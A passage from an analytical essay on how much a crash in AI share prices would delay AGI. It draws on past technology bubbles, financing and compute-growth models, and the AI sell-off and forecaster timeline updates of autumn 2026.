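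| Clean energy, 2008–12 | Cellulosic ethanol, panel makers' finances | Solar capacity and cost |
| 3D printing, 2014–15 | Printers for the home | Industrial printing |
| Genomics, 2000–02 | New medicines | Cost of sequencing |

These five crashes are well-known cases, not a random sample, and the last two were included because they disappointed people. Adding more failures would be easy and would change the count. The crashes also aren't independent, since genomics and internet shares fell in the same market downturn, and clean energy shares fell with almost everything else in 2008.

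Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid such hand-picking by assembling 88 major technologies from the past 150 years, whether or not their shares had boomed, to study why only some innovations produce bubbles. One of their conditions for a bubble is that the public can buy shares in companies devoted to the technology. A list of crashes will therefore leave out any invention that failed before the public could buy such shares.

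Even a perfect list of crashes could mislead a forecaster who only counted what happened afterwards. Imagine 100 technologies whose shares have risen steeply. Seventy will succeed, 28 of them after a crash. The other 30 will stall, and 21 of those will have a crash. Most of the 49 technologies whose shares crash still succeed, but the chance of success is 70% before a crash and 57% after it. The likelihood ratio is 0.57, because 40% of the successful technologies have a crash, compared with 70% of those that stall. To estimate that ratio from history, a forecaster would need to know how often successful and failed technologies each avoided a crash, and nobody has collected those figures.

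### Why shares may fall as a technology spreads

Pástor and Veronesi offer a reason why the shares of a successful technology might crash even if investors behave quite rationally. In their model, a new technology appears and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small companies try it out, and everyone learns from their results. The rest of the economy then decides whether to convert, which is expensive and irreversible. It converts only if the expected yearly gain in productivity is at least:

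−ln(1 − κ) / A + ½ (γ − 1) × A × s²

Here κ is the share of capital that conversion uses up, γ measures how strongly people dislike risk, s² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is larger when there is more time left to benefit. If κ is 10%, γ is 4, A is 10 and s is 2 percentage points, the expected gain must be at least about 1.7 points a year to justify conversion, so a technology that looks only slightly better than the old one stays small-scale.

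While the technology is small, an investor can hold a little of it among many other shares and hardly notice if it fails. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on it, investors can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher return for bearing it. This raises the discount rate, which pushes share prices down. At first, good news about profits outweighs this effect and the shares rise. Later, the higher discount rate outweighs the good news and the shares fall.

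A hypothetical company shows how a share price can fall even as the company's prospects improve. Investors expect it to pay $4 a share next year and 4% more each year after that. Safe bonds yield 3%, and investors want an extra 5 percentage points for an average share. The company's beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the rest of the market, is 1, so investors demand a return of 8% and the price is $100. As the technology starts to spread, the expected payout rises to $5, but beta rises to 1.5, so investors demand 10.5%. The price falls to $77, although the company is doing better than investors had expected.

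Investors in the model never expect a crash. Across 50,000 simulated histories, they earn on average the returns they expected. The rise and fall in share prices appears only when Pástor and Veronesi select the histories in which the economy adopted the technology, as historians do when they study railways and the internet.

Share prices around 2000 fit the model well. The Nasdaq's beta rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002, and shares in the older companies on the other main American exchanges also became much more volatile. Average productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. American railway shares behaved somewhat similarly in the 1850s. Their beta rose sharply and their prices fell until 1857, soon after railways began to expand west of the Mississippi.

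But the model fits the internet evidence imperfectly. In a speech that Pástor and Veronesi quote, Ben Bernanke dated the first acceleration in output per worker to around 1995, years before the economy adopts the internet in their model. The model also leaves out overbuilding, so it cannot explain the unused fibre or the telecom bankruptcies. Both tests also come from technologies that succeeded.

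If AI shares crashed for this reason, forecasters should expect transformative AI sooner. In such a crash, AI shares would move more closely with the rest of the market, and other companies' shares would also become more volatile. But a banking panic could produce the same pattern, so the model is little help in recognising which kind of crash has happened. It is still a good reason not to treat every crash after a boom as proof that investors were foolish.

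### Technologies that already worked

Trains were already running when railway shares collapsed in the 1840s, and the internet was carrying traffic when technology shares crashed in 2000. Investors were unsure how many people would pay, how much they would pay, and which companies would collect the money. Miles of track and gigabytes of traffic measure how widely people built and used technology that engineers already knew how to make.

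Present AI models also work, so these cases make it reasonable to expect that people will keep using them after a crash. But no one has built AGI yet, and developers may still lack something essential. We cannot infer from the growth in internet traffic after 2000 whether they will find it.

Cellulosic ethanol and the medicines that Celera's investors hoped for are closer comparisons, because scientists still had hard problems to solve when the shares fell, and in both cases the wait was long. But two examples are far too few to set a probability, and investors' doubts about unfinished technology can be wrong. In mid-1879, when engineers were still working out how to connect any telephone subscriber to any other, Bell's company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months it settled its dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, and the last shares of the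 same issue sold for $600.

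## How much would a crash itself delay AGI?

Building AGI may take far more chips than developers have now, so a crash could delay it by making money harder to raise. Companies might then spend less on data centres, which would leave them with fewer chips for training models and running experiments, and progress would slow. The effect can weaken at each of these steps.

### From share prices to capital expenditure

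The hyperscalers paid for most of their early AI data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, but that cash no longer covers their spending. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 while generating about $1 trillion of operating cash flow, according to *AI“资本局”* (董, 2026).

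These forecasts allow a rough estimate of the direct damage. If a crash closed the bond market completely, but the companies' other businesses held up and they put all their operating cash into AI, they could still spend $1 trillion in 2027, about a sixth less than planned. That is $250 billion a quarter, compared with the roughly $210 billion that four of them spent in the third quarter of 2026.

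The damage could be worse than this because some of the hyperscalers' operating cash comes from AI developers. FactSet (2026) found signs of dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic across the group. If those two could not raise money, they would pay the hyperscalers less. The hyperscalers' need for outside money is also growing. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reported in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* that, after the October 2026 earnings reports, analysts raised their forecasts of the five companies' spending over three financial years by $189 billion, but their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion.

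Capital expenditure also leaves out data centres that other companies build with borrowed money and rent to the hyperscalers. Morgan Stanley counted $3.1 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments by the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, including $1.1 trillion of payments on leases that have not yet begun. The companies would still owe this money after a crash, which would protect projects already under way, but later projects would need new loans from more nervous lenders.

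Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how far ahead lenders commit money. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Other lenders lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres before construction began. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, before the autumn sell-off, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

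Higher interest rates would do fairly little harm. Broadcom, which benefits when companies deploy more of these chips, guaranteed most of the chip loan. Investors accepted 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. A borrower who repays $100 in five equal yearly instalments pays $23.60 a year at 5.75%, $25.40 at 8.5% and $29.80 at 15%. A rise from 5.75% to 15% therefore increases the payments by 27%. With a fixed budget, a developer whose computing power had been growing fourfold a year would lose about two months of growth. The delay would be much more serious if lenders refused to lend at any interest rate.

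AI developers have no advertising or software business to fall back on, but some now have large revenues. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, so it could probably pay for its current computing from revenue. It could not pay for four times as much a year later unless revenue grew nearly as fast.

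Governments could replace some of the lost money. AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Replacing half of it would cost 1.5% of GDP every year, which is a lot to spend on an industry in which voters have just lost savings. A loan guarantee like Broadcom's would be cheaper, since the state would pay only if borrowers defaulted. A government that saw AGI as a military necessity might do much more.

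### From capital expenditure to chips

A reader of Todd's article on AI shares argued that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader wrote that AI progress depends on steep growth in computing power and algorithms, which in turn depends on steep growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. The iPhone depended less on investment, since Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

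Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he argued that past investment had already determined much of the coming growth in computing power, so a cut might take effect only after a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. The reader accepted this and now thought lower investment and slower progress were less likely to keep reinforcing each other. Todd conceded that more of the money was now borrowed than in 2024, when he wrote the article and expected the hyperscalers' steady revenues to protect investment.

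How long the protection lasts depends on what companies are building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates the time between planning an investment and using the result.

| What a developer must do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
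| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the time a project takes, though there are exceptions. For example, the AI developer xAI completed the first phase of its Colossus data centre in only 122 days.

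Long lead times delay both the harm from a crash and the recovery. If chipmakers cancelled new factories in 2027, developers might not notice a shortage until 2031, and investment that returned in 2029 could not end it before about 2033.

Longer lead times would slow AI even without a crash. Epoch AI calculated that a single developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030 if the trend at the time continued, but only around 2035 after allowing for longer lead times. Someone who measures the effect of a crash against the old trend will therefore blame the crash for delays that would have happened anyway.

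Even if companies stop increasing their spending, their stock of chips keeps growing. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. Suppose the share is the same when a crash comes, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, as it has in the past. If spending then stays flat, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. If spending halves and stays there, the stock still grows about 1.4-fold a year. These figures ignore chips that wear out.

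A brief cut in spending would cause little delay. If companies halved their spending for a year in which their computing power would otherwise have tripled, they would end the year with a third less than planned, or about four months behind.

### Second-hand chips and departing researchers

When a data-centre operator goes bankrupt, its chips still work. Whoever takes them over will probably rent them out for less, so a developer with money can do more research for the same price. The leading developers could expand a lot in this way. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If those two had 20% and the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, they could still triple their own computing power every year for two years, which would bring them to 80%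 of the total.

Computing power can change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, at a time when chips were scarce and rents had risen by about 30%. Cheap computing power after a crash would help for only a few years, because chips go out of date much sooner than the fibre left unused after the telecom crash. It would also help little if OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that had run out of money.

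A crash might drive researchers away too, especially those who joined for the shares. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress would slow by about 12% if a laboratory lost a fifth of its labour, and by 27% if it lost half its research compute. Labour in the formula includes work done by AI, so human departures matter less as AI takes over more of the research. The surviving laboratories will also hire some of the people who leave failing start-ups.

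### Does algorithmic progress depend on growing compute?

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computing power. If it continues at full speed after a crash, developers can make up for many of the chips they don't have. But if it depends on ever larger experiments, a crash slows algorithmic progress as well as the growth in computing power.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens under the second assumption. They measured capability by the time horizon, a statistic from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model it depends on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency:

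growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here is the yearly change in the logarithm. The estimate of s, about 0.45, comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. At that value, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The second equation says where better algorithms come from:

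growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation gives the rate at which progress settles after a change. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress eventually dies away as well, because the same number of experiments produces fewer and fewer improvements. If training and experimental compute grow together, then:

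growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They calculated that AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it comes after growth slows.

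OpenAI made that projection during the boom, so the seven-year delay comes from an expected slowdown, not a crash. A crash would cause further delay only if it cut computing power below the projection. The estimate could also be too low. Whitfill and colleagues found weak evidence that extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales. When they allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

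The result depends heavily on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and note that it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This version still omits AI workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than human staff, although they would need chips to run on.

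### Evidence that algorithms can make up for missing chips

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress might speed up even if training runs grew little, because AI was doing more of the research on algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

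Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* that they may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan's figures show that a developer can produce much better models without much larger training runs, so a crash need not stop progress even if it rules out the next giant run. But the ideas behind those models may have been expensive to develop. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Some of that served customers, but much of it probably went on experiments. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

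*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the progress that came from more training compute from the progress that came from better algorithms. It put 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks, and used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. It attributed the remaining improvement to algorithms. On its central estimate, the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale, and would have gained about 0.3 points a year from better algorithms alone.

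The sixfold figure is very uncertain. One Llama family implies fourfold progress a year and another 20-fold, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold. Progress might also be slower in a crash than a calculation with fixed training compute implies, because researchers found these algorithms while their budgets for experiments were growing quickly.

Some algorithms also bring larger gains at larger scale. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced, but at 10¹⁷ operations it was 28 times as efficient, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. If training runs stop growing, new algorithms will therefore look less impressive. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thought the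 effect was probably small over the few months between models. In his invented example, a yearly gain of about 3-fold falls to 2.5-fold when training compute stays the same.

Research on deliberate limits to computing power gives another clue. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, although the computing power needed for the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling every year.

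Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that developers limit research on more capable AI to 15% of their computing power. In their example, a company now uses 64%, so it would have to cut that share by about three quarters. They roughly estimated that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by one year. Only a very severe crash would reduce research compute that much. But companies under the cap could keep their staff and go on buying chips, which might be impossible in a crash.

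Tadepalli gives more weight to chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. He replied that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as its AI systems became more useful. Once he allowed for those extra chips, he found that AI accounted for less than half of the speed-up. If he is right, losing computing power would slow research even at a laboratory with many AI systems working as researchers.

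The evidence suggests that algorithms would keep improving after a crash, but probably more slowly. Nobody has measured how much more slowly, because research compute at the leading laboratories has only ever grown.

### An example with 1,000 times more effective compute

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on this question. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than developers have today, that their computing power grows 4-fold a year, and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and:

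years to AGI = ln(1,000) / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 2.8

OpenAI achieved roughly fourfold growth in 2024 and 2025. The industry as a whole has grown more slowly, with the computing power of newly sold AI chips rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Now suppose a crash permanently cuts compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, which is about the rate that flat spending would eventually produce. If algorithmic progress continues at 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and AGI takes 4.6 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it falls to about 1.4-fold a year and AGI takes 9.5 years. The table adds a case halfway between these two and repeats the calculation with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6-fold algorithmic progress.

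| | Years to AGI, 3-fold algorithmic progress | Years to AGI, 6-fold algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Crash, algorithms unaffected | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Crash, algorithms slow half as much as compute | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Crash, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 9.5 | 7.4 |

In the first column, the same crash delays AGI by 1.8 years if algorithmic progress doesn't need growing compute and by 6.7 years if it does. In the second column, the delays are 1.0 and 5.3 years. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress shortens the delay by about a year, while making that progress depend on growing compute lengthens it by more than four. Two people who agree on how fast algorithms have improved can therefore still disagree by years about how long a crash would delay AGI.

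The delay also depends on how severe the crash is. With compute growth down only to 2.5-fold a year, AGI would take 3.4 years if algorithmic progress stayed at 3-fold a year, and 4.2 years if it slowed in proportion to compute growth.

### A two-year pause and a permanent slowdown

All these crashes reduce growth immediately and permanently. A real crash would take time to affect the supply of chips, and investors might come back. The next table keeps 3-fold algorithmic progress and varies the timing.

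| What happens to compute growth | Years to AGI, algorithms unaffected | Years to AGI, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Falls to 1.5-fold at once, permanently | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Falls to 1.5-fold after two years, permanently | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Falls to 1.5-fold at once, recovers after two years | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Stops completely for two years, then recovers | 3.9 | 4.8 |

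Todd's point about past investment matters a lot. If chips already on order keep compute growing normally for two years, the longest delay in the table falls from 6.7 years to 1.9, because developers are most of the way to AGI by the time growth slows.

Even a complete two-year stop delays AGI by no more than two years, because developers lose only the progress they would have made in that time. If algorithms keep improving, the delay is 1.1 years. It would be shorter still if later spending returned computing power to its old path, not just its old growth rate, and AGI was far enough away for developers to catch up.

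The delay from a permanent slowdown has no such limit. If AGI needed a million times more effective compute instead of a thousand, it would take 5.6 years without a crash. A two-year fall to 1.5-fold growth would still delay it by only 0.8 years if algorithmic progress were unaffected, or 1.4 years if it slowed in proportion. A permanent fall would delay it by 3.6 years in the first case and 13.4 years in the second.

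Someone who expects AGI within two or three years should therefore expect little delay from lost funding, since most of the chips that matter are already in use, on order or under construction. The delay could be longer if AGI is otherwise due in the late 2030s, depending mainly on whether investment recovers. Railway and fibre construction both stayed low for most of a decade after their crashes. AI companies might recover faster because customers will need to replace worn-out chips, but only if those customers are still willing to pay.

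## What did the AI sell-off of autumn 2026 show?

The fall in AI shares that began in October 2026 is a good test of this reasoning because developers and outside evaluators published an unusual amount of evidence about AI progress in the same weeks. Forecasters could compare that evidence with what investors did.

### Prices from October to December

Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October, when it was worth about $5.7 trillion. In the last week of October, Alphabet lost nearly half a trillion dollars of market value after disappointing results, according to Rapley's *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* (2026). Rapley thought investors had begun to reward companies whose AI spending was already producing revenue and to punish the rest.

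On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its biggest one-day loss since April 2025. Stanciuc reported that Nvidia lost 9.3%, its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost 17.3%, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, at $83 each, in the largest listing ever. The shares reached $115.10 that afternoon but closed at $88.91 the next day, when Nvidia fell 14% and the Nasdaq 5.3%. By then Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its peak value, or more than $2.5 trillion, according to Bomey.

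Prices then recovered for about a week and a half. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought on 1 December that the selling was losing strength. Three days later, Nvidia was down another 8.1% with an hour of trading left, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Nasdaq compared with its October peak |
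|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Sharp fall two days after the midterm elections | −11.9% |
| 20 November | Nvidia reaches 47.5% below its peak | −17.9% |
| 1 December | Partial recovery | −10.1% |
| 4 December | AI shares fall again | −12.4% |

The figure for 20 November measures the fall from 6 October, and the two December figures are calculated from closing levels. According to preliminary figures from The Straits Times, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both closed on 4 December slightly below their levels after the fall of 5 November.

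The sell-off was severe, but by 4 December it had not become an AI market crash, which requires a fall of about half across a group of companies whose value rests mainly on AI. A further fall of about 5% after 20 November would have brought Nvidia's total loss to half. The S&P 500 lost 11.6% over the same period, so Nvidia lost about 41% relative to the market. But Anthropic's shares were still 7% above their offer price on 20 November, and the Nasdaq had lost less than a fifth.

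### Interest rates and debt

The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to reduce inflation, but the yield on ten-year American government bonds rose far too little to explain the fall in AI shares. It was 4.90% just before the fall of 5 November and 5.01% on 4 December. In the constant-growth formula, a company whose r − g is 2 percentage points loses about 5% of its value when the discount rate rises by 0.11 points.

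Yields also fell on the two days when the link is easiest to check. On 5 November the ten-year yield dropped from 4.90% to 4.84% while AI shares collapsed. On 4 December it dropped from 5.07% to 5.01% after news that American employers had cut jobs in November. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, and the AI shares that fell probably did so because of news about AI companies.

Investors may still have demanded a higher return for taking risks. The VIX, an index of how much volatility they expect in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65% on 5 November. Nobody can directly observe the extra return investors demand, so an increase in it remains a possible cause of much of the fall.

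Borrowing had also become harder. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argued that investors had judged how companies finance AI, not AI itself. He cited the European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review*, which found that most American hyperscalers had spent more on AI in 2026 than their operating cash could cover, so they increasingly relied on debt. The bank warned that the boom could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transformed the economy. It also found that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly matched expectations. Reuters reported later in November that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

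Falls in the shares of indebted data-centre operators fit this explanation. CoreWeave's shares lost 9.8% on 5 November and 12% on 4 December. If lenders had become nervous because customers were using less computing power, the operators should also have had idle chips. Instead, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years. These companies have an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's sales support their claim.

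### Votes against data centres

In the midterm elections of 3 November, American voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centres. Croucher links the opposition to electricity prices, which data centres push up more for households than for businesses.

The pattern of losses on 5 November fits the explanation that investors expected less construction. AMD lost far more than the hyperscalers, and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment to data centres, lost 7.5%. The timing fits less well, because the Dow Jones index rose 3% on 4 November, its largest gain on the day after a midterm election since 1982, and AI shares collapsed only the next day. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the votes meant, or something else may have started the selling.

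A moratorium could delay AGI by limiting the supply of computing power, but it is no evidence about how hard AGI is to build.

### Nvidia's own troubles

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Reuters reported on 20 November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting. On 4 December another report said that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late. Members of Congress were also asking how some of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China.

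These troubles explain part of Nvidia's fall but much less of the wider sell-off. Nvidia lost 23%, or roughly $0.9 trillion, in the week ending 20 November, while all Nasdaq companies together lost more than $4 trillion. On 4 December Broadcom fell 8.1% and AMD 7.8%, about as much as Nvidia, though neither was about to miss a filing deadline.

Meanwhile Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and raised its forecast for 2027. This is strong evidence that customers still wanted computing power, though the accounting investigation weakens it. Nvidia has also invested in its customers and backed their data-centre loans, so some of the demand for its chips depends on its own money. The company now says it will be more selective about such support.

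The news closest to a disappointment about AI itself was a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within a day. The report alone is weak evidence about what OpenAI's models can do, because the company's revenue could still be growing quickly if the targets were ambitious, and it may have lost customers to Anthropic.

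### What was happening to the technology

AI systems solved several famous problems while the shares were falling. On 6 October, the day Nvidia's shares peaked, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recorded on his blog. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. These results show that the systems can reason very well about problems whose answers a computer can check, but they are weaker evidence about work in which success is harder to recognise.

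On 5 November, the day of the sharp fall, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

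In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much more research labour a doubling implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. For better algorithms alone to double the overall pace, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If experiments and labour are about equally important in finding them, research labour must be multiplied by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9. Cotra also allowed for new ideas becoming harder to find, and put the current figure at about 10. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated 12.

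The match between those two figures is suggestive, but both are rough. People often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and Tadepalli attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for Anthropic's extra chips.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist gave another explanation in a new comment under *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, there is less reason to expect the acceleration to be self-reinforcing, although Anthropic's models were still improving quickly.

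OpenAI's figures also suggest faster progress. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicted unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

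Several people doubted that this was a lasting change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Such a catch-up would happen only once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI had measured it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. Kaplan noted that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which gives recent models many of their abilities.

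Two broader capability indexes show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

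These disputes matter less than they seem to for explaining a crash, because neither side describes a stall in capabilities. Even if gw and nostalgebraist are both right, pretraining worked again once OpenAI fixed its problems, and reasoning training worked for a second company.

The best contrary evidence came on 17 November, when Epoch AI published a test based on its own work. None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when Epoch AI graded its work by hand. These results are a good reason to doubt that AGI had already arrived, and to avoid judging a model by its mathematics. But one round of testing cannot show whether the gap between models and employees is closing, so it is weak evidence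 that progress has stalled.

All of this was public, so the fall in share prices should change a forecast only if investors knew something the public did not.

### Forecasters moved the other way

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in the middle of the sell-off. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. An AI company that reached this milestone would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of that milestone arriving before 2029.

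They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is close to the project's demanding definition of AGI.

Their biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. None of these methods uses share prices.

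A change this large may be an overreaction, because it is based mainly on one assessment of one company. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. If nostalgebraist's explanation is correct, the assumption that AI caused most of the speed-up is wrong and the new dates are too early.

Other forecasters were also moving towards earlier dates. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. On 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

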